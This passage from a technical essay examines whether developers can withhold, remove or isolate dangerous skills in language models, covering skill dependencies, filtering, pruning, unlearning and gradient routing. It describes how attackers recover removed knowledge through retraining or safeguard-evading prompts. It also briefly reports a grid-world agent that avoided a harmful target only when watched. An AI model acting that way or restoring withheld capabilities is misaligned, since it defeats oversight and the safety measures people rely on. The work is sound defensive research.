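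The result was different when models had seen no combinations. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) trained models on two operations separately and then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to try to teach them to do one after the other. This worked only if the pretraining data included some examples of the combined task. When 2.5% of the data were such examples, the models got 75% of answers exactly right. Wei and colleagues found something similar when fine-tuning language models. Training on 4,000 single-skill instructions left the score on their test of complex instructions at about −23, and adding 500 two-skill instructions raised it to about 24.

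These results are compatible if models have to learn a general ability to combine skills, but need only a few examples to learn it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* offers some evidence for this. The paper tracked how a model learned simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and composite ones, such as doing that and then putting the word in capitals. It predicted the learning curve of each composite task from those of other tasks that the model represented similarly. Leaving the other composite tasks out of the prediction raised the average error by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that composite tasks have something in common that their simple parts lack. If this is a quantum for combining skills, nearly every multi-step task shares it, and a developer can't withhold it from a general-purpose model.

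Later theories keep the random graph but change what it represents. Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, adds the learning process and finds that skills emerge once the ratio of training texts to skills passes a threshold. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) links skills directly to one another and counts a task as learned when all its skills belong to the largest connected group. By the standard formula for random graphs, a task with ten skills has about a 10% chance of being learned when skills average two links each, 54% with three links and 93% with five. Removing the link between two skills rarely separates them, because the model can usually connect them through other skills. To stop the model from combining them, a developer would have to cut every link to one of the two, which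 would also stop the model from combining that skill with any other.

The weakest assumption in these arguments is that skills appear together at random. Wei and colleagues say individual skills are plentiful in training data, but the frequencies of complex combinations follow a power law, so many combinations are very rare. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) tests models on combinations from its whole list of skills because combining two rhetorical skills might be easier than combining a rhetorical skill with a logical one. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, science and code, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls in each. The case for withholding a combination is strongest when its skills come from different clusters and rarely appear together in other text.

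A combination may also depend on a specific fact that connects its parts. In a mathematical analysis of simplified networks, Rydel (2026), *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, found that they can learn both premises of an inference and still fail to draw the conclusion. Adding one linking fact can then make many such inferences possible at once. In the quantization model's terms, the linking fact would be a quantum that many combinations share. A developer who withheld it could block all of them, including any the developer wanted to keep, and a filter that missed it could make them all possible.

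## Skills that depend on other skills

A prerequisite is a quantum that a network must learn before it can learn another in reasonable time. A simple example is a linking fact that many inferences need. The arithmetic of adding and removing skills mostly leaves out prerequisites because it assumes that quanta are independent. But Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that quanta might form a "hierarchical dependency graph". If they do, removing one skill can also remove several others, and adding one can require teaching several.

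### A small dependency graph

In a dependency graph, an arrow runs from each prerequisite quantum to each quantum that needs it. A network can learn a quantum only if it already has all the prerequisites. The arrows therefore cannot form a loop, because the network could not learn any quantum in the loop first. In the original quantization model, the graph has no arrows.

The table adds dependency arrows to the six invented quanta from the example about exploiting, repairing and explaining a bug. "Lost" counts the named quantum and any others that a model fails to learn if the developer withholds it. "Needed" counts the quanta that a model with none of the six would have to learn to acquire the named quantum.

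| Quantum | Direct prerequisites | Lost | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | None | 5 | 1 |
| Finding the bug | Reading code | 3 | 2 |
| Writing code | Reading code | 3 | 2 |
| Taking control of a program's memory | Finding the bug, writing code | 1 | 4 |
| Testing a fix | Finding the bug, writing code | 1 | 4 |
| Writing clear prose | None | 1 | 1 |

If the developer withholds the quantum for reading code, the model can't learn any of the other skills except writing clear prose. Withholding memory control doesn't prevent it from learning any other skill, because none of them depend on it. But a developer who wanted to add memory control to a model with none of these skills would have to teach it four quanta.

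The last two columns both add up to 14. The two totals are equal for any dependency graph, because every case of one quantum depending on another, directly or through a chain, adds one to each column. On average, removing a quantum therefore disables as many others as adding one requires, but it is the basic quanta whose removal disables many others and the advanced ones that need many others in place first.

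Suppose quantum k is a prerequisite of quanta 2k and 2k + 1. The network from the earlier calculations has 100 quanta, α at 0.4, and a loss of 1 bit on any example that needs a missing quantum. Withholding quantum 5 prevents it from learning 30 others and raises the mean loss by about 0.099 bits, compared with 0.034 if quanta were independent. Withholding quantum 60 blocks no others, because the network wouldn't learn quanta 120 and 121 anyway. In a network that has learned 1,000 quanta, withholding quantum 60 blocks 30 others. A skill that a developer can leave out of one model without blocking any others may therefore be a prerequisite for many skills that its successor would learn.

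### Frequency divided by difficulty

A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether quanta depend on one another. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) derive the same power law from a graph of dependencies between quanta. Deeper levels of the graph contain more quanta, and each is needed less often in text. If the frequency at a given depth falls as a fixed power of the total number of quanta down to that depth, then frequency falls with rank as the original model assumes, and the loss formula follows. They tested this on an artificial task with a built-in hierarchy. The measured exponents for network size were within 6% of the prediction, while those for data were off by 10 to 27% and varied with the part of the curve used for the fit.

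What changes is the order of learning. In their theory, the time a network needs to learn quantum q is proportional to

κ_q(I) / p_q

Here p_q is the share of examples that require the quantum, as before, and I is the set of quanta the network already has. The new term κ_q(I), called conditional complexity, measures how hard the quantum is to learn given I. The paper's example is a network learning to compute x⁸. Learning this directly may be much harder than first learning to square a number and then applying that three times, so a network that can already square has a much lower κ for x⁸. A prerequisite in this sense may only make the next quantum easier to learn, without being strictly necessary.

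Dependencies between skills can also change with the data. In a two-level version of the artificial task, Minniti and colleagues varied how often advanced tasks appeared in the training data relative to the basic tasks they were built from. When the ratio was 1.1, the network learned the basic tasks first. When it was 5, the network learned most of the advanced tasks first, apparently directly, without using the basic ones. A developer who withholds only the prerequisites of an advanced skill may therefore fail to block it, because the network may find another way to learn the skill if plenty of examples of it remain.

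Minniti and colleagues did not test the theory on ordinary text or large language models. They also acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines, in which case discrete steps would not describe their learning accurately.

### Sixteen bits, or four groups of four

The clearest demonstration that a network may need to learn some skills before others comes from an experiment designed to produce that effect. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines whether a developer can train a strong specialised network using only data from its speciality. It extends the multitask sparse parity dataset from the 2023 paper, in which each subtask is to say whether the number of ones among a few particular bits is odd or even. In the new dataset, compositional multitask sparse parity, an input can call for several subtasks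 at once.

Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stood for a subtask that depended on four task bits, and no two subtasks shared a task bit. If only one control bit was on, the network had to output the parity of that subtask's four bits. If all four were on, it had to output the parity of all 16 bits together. The data had no labels showing which bits belonged to which subtask.

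They first trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and different random starting weights, on equal numbers of examples of the four simple subtasks and their combination. After learning the simple subtasks, 27 of the networks learned the combination within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the combination alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

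The original quantization model predicts that a network would learn all five kinds of input in the mixed data at about the same time, because they were equally common. It also predicts that leaving out the simple subtasks would make the combination five times faster to learn, because its share of the data rose from a fifth to the whole. But the networks trained only on the combination failed to learn it, even with up to 50 times as many examples of it as a typical successful network had received in the mixed data, which was at most about 40 million.

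Parity gives no credit for a partial answer, so a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits gets almost no signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64. The simple subtasks let the network find the relevant bits in groups of four, and there are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that the first hidden layer then computes the four small parities and the second combines them, which is about as hard as a parity of four bits.

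Depth helped, as this explanation would suggest. On the mixed data, 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the combination, and they took much longer than the networks with two. Widening the single layer to 361 neurons, which gave both kinds of network about 25,600 parameters, did not help, and only 16 of 40 succeeded. The difference in speed is better evidence than the gap between 27 and 19 successes, which is small enough to be partly luck. The networks with one hidden layer also learned faster when the data included the simple subtasks, although they had no second layer in which to combine the results. Some of the subtasks' benefit must therefore come from something other than building one layer on another.

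Supplying the prerequisites doesn't guarantee the advanced skill. In the experiment, 13 of the 40 deeper networks failed to learn it even with all four simple subtasks in their training data.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that developers can train good specialised systems on narrow data in many fields, and that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. Parity is an extreme case, because most real skills give some reward for partial progress. A model that has learned half the rules of chess notation predicts the notation better than one that has learned none. Still, Michaud and his colleagues think the effect may partly explain why general models do well at narrow tasks. If so, a developer who wants only one advanced skill may have to train a model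 on a broad range of data first. In the same paper, they also tried to cut skills out of trained networks, which the section on trained networks covers.

### The order in which language models learn

If some skills depend on others, language models should learn simple skills before the ones built from them, and every model should learn them in much the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* calls this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis and tests it with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks included copying a string, turning a word into capitals, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing short sums. Most composite tasks chained simple ones, for example translating "hello" into French and then writing the answer backwards.

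The researchers used open models whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia, and a pair called Amber and Crystal. The researchers sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80%.

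The models learned skills in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, even though Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal largely on code. These correlations are better evidence for a common Q Sequence than correlated benchmark scores, because they reflect when each model learned a skill and not just how good the finished models are.

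The agreement depends on how the researchers defined learning. When they instead used the checkpoint at which a model reached half of its own best accuracy on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. They argue that a fixed accuracy level is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed level may also overstate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking, so tasks too hard for every model raise the correlation between models.

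Composite tasks usually appeared no earlier than their parts. This held in 54 of the 76 cases the researchers checked. In 19 cases the composite task appeared before one of its parts, and in 3 it appeared before both.

This pattern is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. The score on an all-or-nothing task will usually cross 80% after the scores of its parts, even if each part was easy to learn on its own. A difference in frequency would also produce this order, as would the domino effect, in which a network learns a rare skill faster once it has finished learning a common one. The researchers say that they designed the dependencies into the tasks and that these may not match what the models compute. Showing that one skill is a prerequisite for another requires an experiment that removes or adds the first and measures the effect on the second.

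### Measuring dependence by changing the data

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, drew an arrow from one skill to another if a language model trained on an equal mix of the two needed no more data to learn the second than one trained on the second alone. An arrow therefore means that the first skill helps a model learn the second, but the second may not logically require the first.

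In one test, a model with 125 million parameters solved puzzles by following a chain of statements about whether letters stand for 0 or 1. It learned to work out the third letter with 36% fewer training steps when its data also included questions about the first two. In another test, a model trained on a mixture of Spanish question writing, English question writing, and question answering in both languages had a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than a model trained on that skill alone, although the mixture contained only a quarter as much Spanish question writing.

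Some arrows in the dependency graph don't reflect logical requirements. When the model learned three-digit addition, practice on the tens digit helped it learn the ones digit, even though calculating the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. So a developer can't reliably draw the graph by thinking about what a task requires.

How many arrows appear also depends on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen, Roberts and colleagues estimated the share of all possible arrows that were present in three datasets:

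| Dataset | What counted as a skill | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Pile of Law (legal text) | Source of the text | 3.9% |
| Natural Instructions | Category of task | 42.7% |

In the Alpaca data, nearly every skill helped every other, so a developer could hardly affect one without affecting the rest. In the legal data, the skills were almost independent, as in the original quantization model. The same paper found that sorting text by an obvious label often did not reveal useful dependencies. A language model's real graph of skill dependencies, if it has one, may therefore be quite different from one based on named subjects.

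The Skill-It method uses the graph to keep shifting the mixture of training data towards skills the model hasn't yet learned and their prerequisites. In continued training of a 3-billion-parameter model, 1 billion tokens chosen this way gave higher accuracy on a set of standard tests than 3 billion tokens drawn evenly from the available sources.

These gains are much smaller than the effect in the parity experiment. If a prerequisite saves 36% of the training steps, leaving it out means the advanced skill takes about 1.6 times as many steps, which a developer with a large corpus could easily manage. Leaving out the simple subtasks in the parity experiment meant the combination needed at least 50 times as many examples, and possibly made it impossible to learn in practice. How much prerequisites matter to a developer depends on whether real ones are more like the letter puzzles or more like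 parity. Measurements on real text so far suggest mild dependence, but they come from small models and from skills that the models could already partly do.

### Dependence in layers

Some theories assume strict prerequisites. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, skills come in levels, and a model acquires a skill only if it has learned at least one relevant concept from the training text and has all the skill's prerequisites on the level below. These concepts correspond to the quanta in the quantization model. The model can combine two skills on the same level only if it has the prerequisites of both.

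Small gaps in basic skills therefore become larger at higher levels. If γ is the share of skills on one level that belong to its largest connected group, and each skill on the next level has σ prerequisites, the formula for the chance of a direct link between two skills on that next level contains the factor γ^(2σ). With three prerequisites per skill, this factor is 0.53 when γ is 0.9 and 0.12 when γ is 0.7. On this theory, blocking a moderate share of basic skills does much more damage to the levels above than to the basic level.

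The theory also explains why a model's score on a benchmark may stop rising for a while and then jump. If the benchmark needs skills from two widely separated levels, the score rises when the lower level becomes connected, stays flat, and rises again when the higher level does. A dangerous ability that has leveled off may therefore not have reached its limit. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses a similar hierarchy but counts a skill as acquired only once a model has learned a set number of its associated concepts, instead of just one. Both theories are mathematical models and do not map the skills inside a trained network.

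### Basic skills are hard to remove, advanced skills are hard to add alone

Dependencies make basic skills harder to exclude for two reasons. First, withholding a basic quantum also blocks every quantum that depends on it, as in the code example. Second, basic quanta tend to be common. If a network uses a prerequisite every time it uses the quantum that depends on it, the prerequisite must be at least as common. In the filtering calculation, common quanta were the hardest to keep out because the filter must catch nearly all of their examples. For a basic skill, those examples include the text that teaches every advanced skill that depends on it.

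An advanced quantum on which nothing else depends is the best candidate for selective exclusion. It is usually rare, so a filter can miss a larger share of its examples and still prevent the model from learning it, and removing it harms no other skill. The case for removing such a skill is no weaker when skills depend on one another. In the code example, memory control can be removed just as cleanly with dependencies between skills as without them.

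A developer can add a basic skill by supplying examples of it, but examples of an advanced skill may do nothing until the model has learned the skills it depends on. The multiplication factor from the section on adding skills covers only the advanced quantum. If its prerequisites are also missing, the developer has to raise the frequency of each one above the threshold too, or build a larger model that learns them anyway. It may therefore be impossible to train a small model specialised in one advanced skill from that skill's data alone.

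A developer who knows the steps of a skill can train a model on them directly. Minniti and colleagues trained a transformer to write out numbers in English, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. It did badly on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, because its 300 training examples contained few of them. So they wrote a short program for the task, divided it into 20 subroutines, and trained a separate network to follow it. They then trained an ordinary transformer to match that network's intermediate results as well as the right answers. The share of numbers it wrote correctly rose from 84.9% to 94.7% overall, and from 61.7% to 89.0% for numbers with zeros in the middle. This method requires a program for the skill, which nobody can write for most of the skills a developer would want to add.

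### Relearning a removed skill

An advanced skill that is easy to remove may also be easy to restore. This is an inference from the theory, since no experiment in this section removed an advanced skill and then tried to teach it back. A model that lacks only memory control still has the three quanta below it. In the formula of Minniti and colleagues, its κ for memory control is therefore as low as it can be, and someone retraining the model can use only examples about memory control, which makes p close to 1.

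If the threshold for learning a skill is 1,000 examples and the skill helps on one token in a million, ordinary pretraining takes a billion tokens to teach it. An attacker who already has the relevant text needs to supply only the 1,000 examples. The parity experiment suggests that far more examples would be needed if the model lacked the prerequisite skills. A network that had learned the four simple subtasks would face something like a four-bit problem, but a network that had learned none of them did not solve the 16-bit problem in 2 billion examples.

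A developer could make relearning harder by also withholding a skill's prerequisites, but the model would lose more skills with each layer withheld. In the code example, withholding memory control alone removes one quantum, and an attacker must restore only that one. Withholding writing code removes three, but the attacker must restore two to get memory control back. Withholding reading code means the attacker must restore four, but it makes the model useless for programming.

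The filtered models that resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on biology are consistent with this argument. Their developers had withheld a whole subject, so an attacker had to restore many facts, possibly including some that others depend on. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining relative to their original training, as one would expect if larger models already have more of the prerequisites, but their experiment did not isolate that cause. If the inference is right, filtering protects a model best when much knowledge is missing and the facts are hard to find, and least when only a single step is missing from an otherwise complete skill.

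### Which kind dangerous skills are

Dependence between skills can help or hinder safety, depending on where dangerous skills sit in the graph. The studies above provide only indirect evidence on this, because none of them located a dangerous skill in the graph. Their tasks were puzzles, string operations, translation and everyday instructions.

Knowledge of hazardous biology seems to be relatively advanced. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered it out, their models showed no clear decline in school or college biology, as one would expect if little else depends on it. Hacking looks mixed. Claude Opus 5's success at finding vulnerabilities is consistent with that skill following almost automatically from reading and writing code. Its weaker record on exploits is consistent with a more advanced quantum that requires a separate step the model lacks, though the gap has other possible explanations.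 A tendency to comply with harmful requests is probably the hardest to exclude, because it uses mostly basic quanta.

Several skills that developers want for safety also seem advanced. A small model has to understand a larger model's work well enough to spot errors in it, so it probably needs many of the same prerequisite skills as the larger model. Extra examples of error-spotting may not help a model that lacks those skills.

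Some safety skills may depend on dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could not learn to refuse only some medical questions, probably because telling a dangerous question from a similar harmless one takes some of the knowledge that the filter removed. A model that monitors other models for signs of weapons research may also need dangerous knowledge. A developer may then need two models, one without that knowledge for the public and one with it for monitoring.

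The test that Chen, Roberts and colleagues used could answer the question more directly. A team could choose harmless stand-ins for dangerous and safety-relevant skills, train small models on each skill alone and on even mixtures of each pair, and see which skills reduce the training needed to learn others. With 20 skills, this would take 20 single-skill runs and 190 mixed ones, not counting repeats with different random starting weights. The test would have to include the basic skills that general text teaches, because a graph of only the advanced skills would make them look more independent than they are.

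## Removing a skill from a trained network

Withholding data only works before a model is trained. A developer who finds a dangerous skill in a finished model could train a new model on filtered text, but finding the skill in the existing weights and deleting it would be much cheaper. Under the quantization model, this seems easy. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, as the capacity argument assumes, a network with 100 quanta uses about 1% of its weights for each, and the developer only has to set the right 1% to zero.

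The capacity argument relies only on the average number of parameters per quantum. A network can average a million parameters per quantum without reserving any particular million for one quantum. If skills overlap in the weights, removing one damages others, even when no other task uses the deleted quantum.

### Skills that overlap in the weights

A network can gain a skill all at once and still spread it over many neurons, the units that make up its layers. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent skill A by setting both to 1, and skill B by setting the first to 1 and the second to −1. Later layers detect A by adding the two values and B by subtracting the second from the first. When A is active, the sum is 2 and the difference is 0, and when B is active these are reversed, so the two skills don't interfere.

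If a developer deletes the first neuron, the sum for A falls to 1 and the difference becomes −1, which is a false signal for B. Deleting a single neuron cannot remove only A. Skill A lies along the direction (1, 1), which runs across both neurons. The developer can remove A without affecting B by subtracting the part of the layer's activity along that direction.

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also store more features than they have dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so three features have to overlap, for instance by pointing 120 degrees apart. Deleting one of the three directions shortens the other two by 13% and leaves them pointing in opposite directions. Networks can tolerate the overlap because most features are absent from most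 inputs, so two overlapping features are rarely active together.

The overlaps are smaller in large layers. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, deleting one random direction removes on average only 0.05% of the squared length of any other. Deleting 200 directions, which removing a whole subject might require, removes about 10% of the squared length of every other feature in the layer. These figures assume random directions, and related features probably overlap more.

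Superposition is one possible reason why neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. Michaud and colleagues note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that some architectures also don't push a network to line its features up with individual neurons, and that some of the mixing may be accidental. Under any of these explanations, even a private quantum can share its neurons with other quanta.

### Cutting neurons out of small networks

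The second half of *On the creation of narrow AI* tests whether a developer can make a broad network narrow by pruning (deleting) some of its neurons. The method scores each neuron by deleting it, along with all its incoming and outgoing weights, and measuring how much the average loss on the wanted task changes. It then prunes neurons, starting with those whose deletion changed the loss least.

The networks had learned compositional multitask sparse parity, which consists of simple parity problems and combinations of them. This time there were two skill trees, each with three simple subtasks and one combination of all three. The trees used different bits and no input required both, so there was no obvious reason for training to mix them. Michaud and colleagues tried to remove one tree's combination while keeping the other's.

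Pruning alone soon damaged the wanted skill, so they trained each pruned network on that skill for another 1,000 steps. That was too few steps to learn the combination from scratch, so any network that recovered must have kept some of the original mechanism. They then pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the wanted skill, and checked whether brief training could also bring back the unwanted one.

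After the procedure, a network could often recover the unwanted skill, at least partly. Some neurons mattered for most subtasks, including ones in different trees. The amount of entanglement varied with the random seed that set a network's starting weights, and in some networks the procedure removed the unwanted skill permanently. Two networks with the same architecture, data and skills can therefore differ in how cleanly a developer can separate those skills.

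An extra stage of training before pruning worked much better. For 10,000 steps, they trained the networks on the wanted combination with a penalty called group lasso, which adds up the size of each neuron's weights:

penalty = λ × (size of neuron 1 + size of neuron 2 + …)

The size of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ, here 0.001, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks small neurons as strongly as large ones, so a neuron that does nothing for the training task shrinks to zero. After training with this penalty, the networks kept the wanted skill under heavier pruning, and no level of pruning recovered the unwanted one.

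This method is better for isolating one skill than for removing one. The training data contained only the skill to keep, so the penalty could erase everything else. To remove one skill from a general model this way, a developer would have to include all the other skills in the data, which might mean repeating much of the original training.

### Pruning on digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues also tried pruning on more natural tasks. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and the narrow task was to recognise only the even digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7% of test images correctly. They compared two kinds of pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one. They measured how many neurons and training examples each method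 needed to reach 97% accuracy.

Both kinds of pruning needed fewer examples than the other methods for a network of the same size. Distillation and training from scratch could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while aggressive pruning could. Cutting the network to its final size quickly and then repairing the damage with ordinary training often worked best.

For a language model, they started with Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and chose predicting Python code as the narrow task. Deleting each neuron in turn to measure its effect would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They pruned between half and 95% of the neurons, along with at least half of the dimensions that carry information between layers, and then trained the pruned model further on Python files. For a given amount of Python data, this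 gave a lower loss than training a model of the same size from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama model.

Choosing which parts to delete made almost no difference in the end. In one comparison, half the neurons and a fifth of the between-layer dimensions were deleted. Targeted pruning was better at first, but by the time the targeted model had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, a randomly pruned model had reached 1.301. If the network had contained a separate set of Python neurons, random deletion should have destroyed many of them and left a lasting gap between the two models.

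Such a set could still exist despite this result. Training after pruning may repair almost any damage when there is enough data, and the scores were only estimates of each deletion's effect. These estimates correlated fairly well with the true effect for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for the between-layer dimensions (0.05), so the targeted deletions of those dimensions were close to random.

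Michaud and colleagues did not test which abilities the pruned language models had lost or how pruning affected performance on the odd digits, and they say the paper would be more complete if they had. Their experiments show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small specialized model, but a Python model made this way might still retain a good deal of knowledge about biology.

### Unlearning usually hides a skill

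Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Most train the model further, for instance to give uninformative answers on a subject or to scramble its internal processing of that subject. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez and colleagues, 2025), a review, argues that such methods can't be a complete answer to dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, because removing it can hurt the beneficial uses and a model may combine harmless facts for a harmful purpose.

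Removal is also unreliable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that the missing information can often be recovered by training on the removed subject or on unrelated tasks, by using prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, or by rephrasing the question. Pruning after training has a similar weakness. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which models relearned a pruned concept very quickly.

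In the quantization model's terms, most unlearning probably leaves the quanta in the weights and disrupts the route by which the network uses them. Restoring that route should take far fewer examples than learning the quanta from scratch. This suggests testing any removal method by comparing how much data the model needs to relearn the skill with how much is needed by a model trained on data from which the skill was filtered out. By that standard, the most promising alternatives to filtering determine in advance where the model will store a skill.

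### Routing a skill to its own place

Gradient routing lets developers remove a skill by controlling which weights learn from which data. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues block some of those changes, so that examples of an unwanted skill mainly affect one chosen part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part.

The first test of gradient routing used a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The researchers tried to remove its ability to write stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed the gradients from chosen words in the unwanted stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and repaired the model with a few steps of training on other stories. When every unwanted story was labelled,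 a model trained on filtered data was harder to retrain on the unwanted stories than the routed model. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but it also worsened the model's performance on the other stories, and the damage grew as more data was routed.

Routing still works when some labels are missing because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful about the unwanted subject, they also help to predict unlabelled text about it. This reduces the errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model. The words most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Absorption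 could therefore also draw harmless related knowledge into the part of the network that the developer deletes.

Their largest test, on a model with 700 million parameters, was closer to a real hazard. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neuron positions in each of eight layers. At first, deleting those positions hurt the model's performance on ordinary text slightly more than on hazardous biology text, so they repaired the model with 32 steps of general training. They then retrained it on two examples of hazardous biology. Its loss on such text stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The removal was selective but modest, and retraining on two examples is a weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

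The same approach may work on behaviour, which data filters handle badly. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the trainer could see the outcome of only some episodes. They routed the labelled episodes to a separate module for each behaviour, then used only the diamond module after training. With 5% of episodes labelled, this did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when the trainer was watching and to seek it otherwise. Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic.

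### What gradient masking costs

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, and measured its drawbacks in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles in the usual way.

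For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). The table expresses the effect on each subject as a loss of training compute. A loss of 38% means an ordinary model would have needed 38% less compute to do equally well, and a negative figure is a gain. The last column gives the amount of biology text that brought each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

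| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge. It harmed neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. It also lowered general knowledge by about 5% (6% elsewhere in the paper), while both filters raised it because they replaced the missing articles with more general text. A model treated with a standard unlearning method relearned biology with only 13 million tokens, about a seventh as many as the masked model needed.

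The masked model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally weak on general knowledge, its relearning curve eventually met that of the weak filter.

Masking should help most when some of the data is mislabelled. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share, which they call leakage, was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

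A filter that misses 5% of the examples of a skill delays learning it 20-fold. If only 1% of what the missed examples teach leaks into the permanent weights, the delay becomes 2,000-fold. This assumes that leakage stays low for a narrow skill in a large model, which nobody has shown.

A developer might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users and delete the reserved weights only from the public version. With full masking, the complete model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute loss of 85%. Loosening the masks made the complete model much better at biology and still allowed strong removal.

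### One network with several removable parts

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built a network for this purpose. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes the core, and a developer can switch off any module when running the model.

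Researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, plus 1% as much text on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. Switching off the module for a subject had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data, both on that subject and on everything else. Producing five versions took five training runs with filtering but only one with the modular network. The modules also worked together when several were switched on, although the network had never trained that way.

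A simpler method did about as well when all the labels were correct. It trains a model without the sensitive subjects and then adds a small set of extra weights for each one. The modular network was clearly better when half the data had no labels. With its modules off, its loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both the simpler method and filtering.

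Even perfect filtering leaves a model with much of its ability on the removed subject, so a figure of 60% is not as high as it may sound. In an experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. Predicting such a story mostly requires general language skills. In the quantization model's terms, most of the quanta involved are shared with other text, and the missing private ones account for a small part of the loss.

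This may also help explain why filtering seems to have a stronger effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found, like Rathi and Radford, that filtering set larger models back further on the removed subject. They suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, while larger models gain more from subject-specific knowledge. Larger models were also more resistant to retraining, but the attack always used about half a million tokens per subject, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data.

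All these experiments measured loss, and none tested whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Routing also can't separate skills that depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the dangerous skill may necessarily harm the model's grasp of biology. They claim only that routing may make this trade-off more efficient.

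The developer must also choose the subjects before training begins. If they don't realize a skill is dangerous until the model has learned it, routing doesn't help, and they must go back to searching the weights.

### Searching the weights for quanta

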